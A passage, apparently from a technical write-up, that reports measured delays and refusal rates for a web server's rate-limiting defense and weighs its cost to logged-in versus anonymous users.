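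The global limit alone gave nearly the same result at 14.95 a second, with a delay of 94 milliseconds and 51.9% refusals. The other controls matter more when the operator loosens the global limit. At 32 a second, they kept the delay for logged-in users at 76 milliseconds, compared with 1,623 milliseconds for the global limit alone.

Even under normal traffic, the defense delays or refuses some legitimate requests. It cut the P99 delay for logged-in users from 166 to 91 milliseconds but raised it to 260 for the others, and it refused just over 1% of requests from both groups. A business whose customers all have accounts could easily accept this, but a public website that lets anyone upload a photo would be protecting its servers largely by making its own visitors wait longer.
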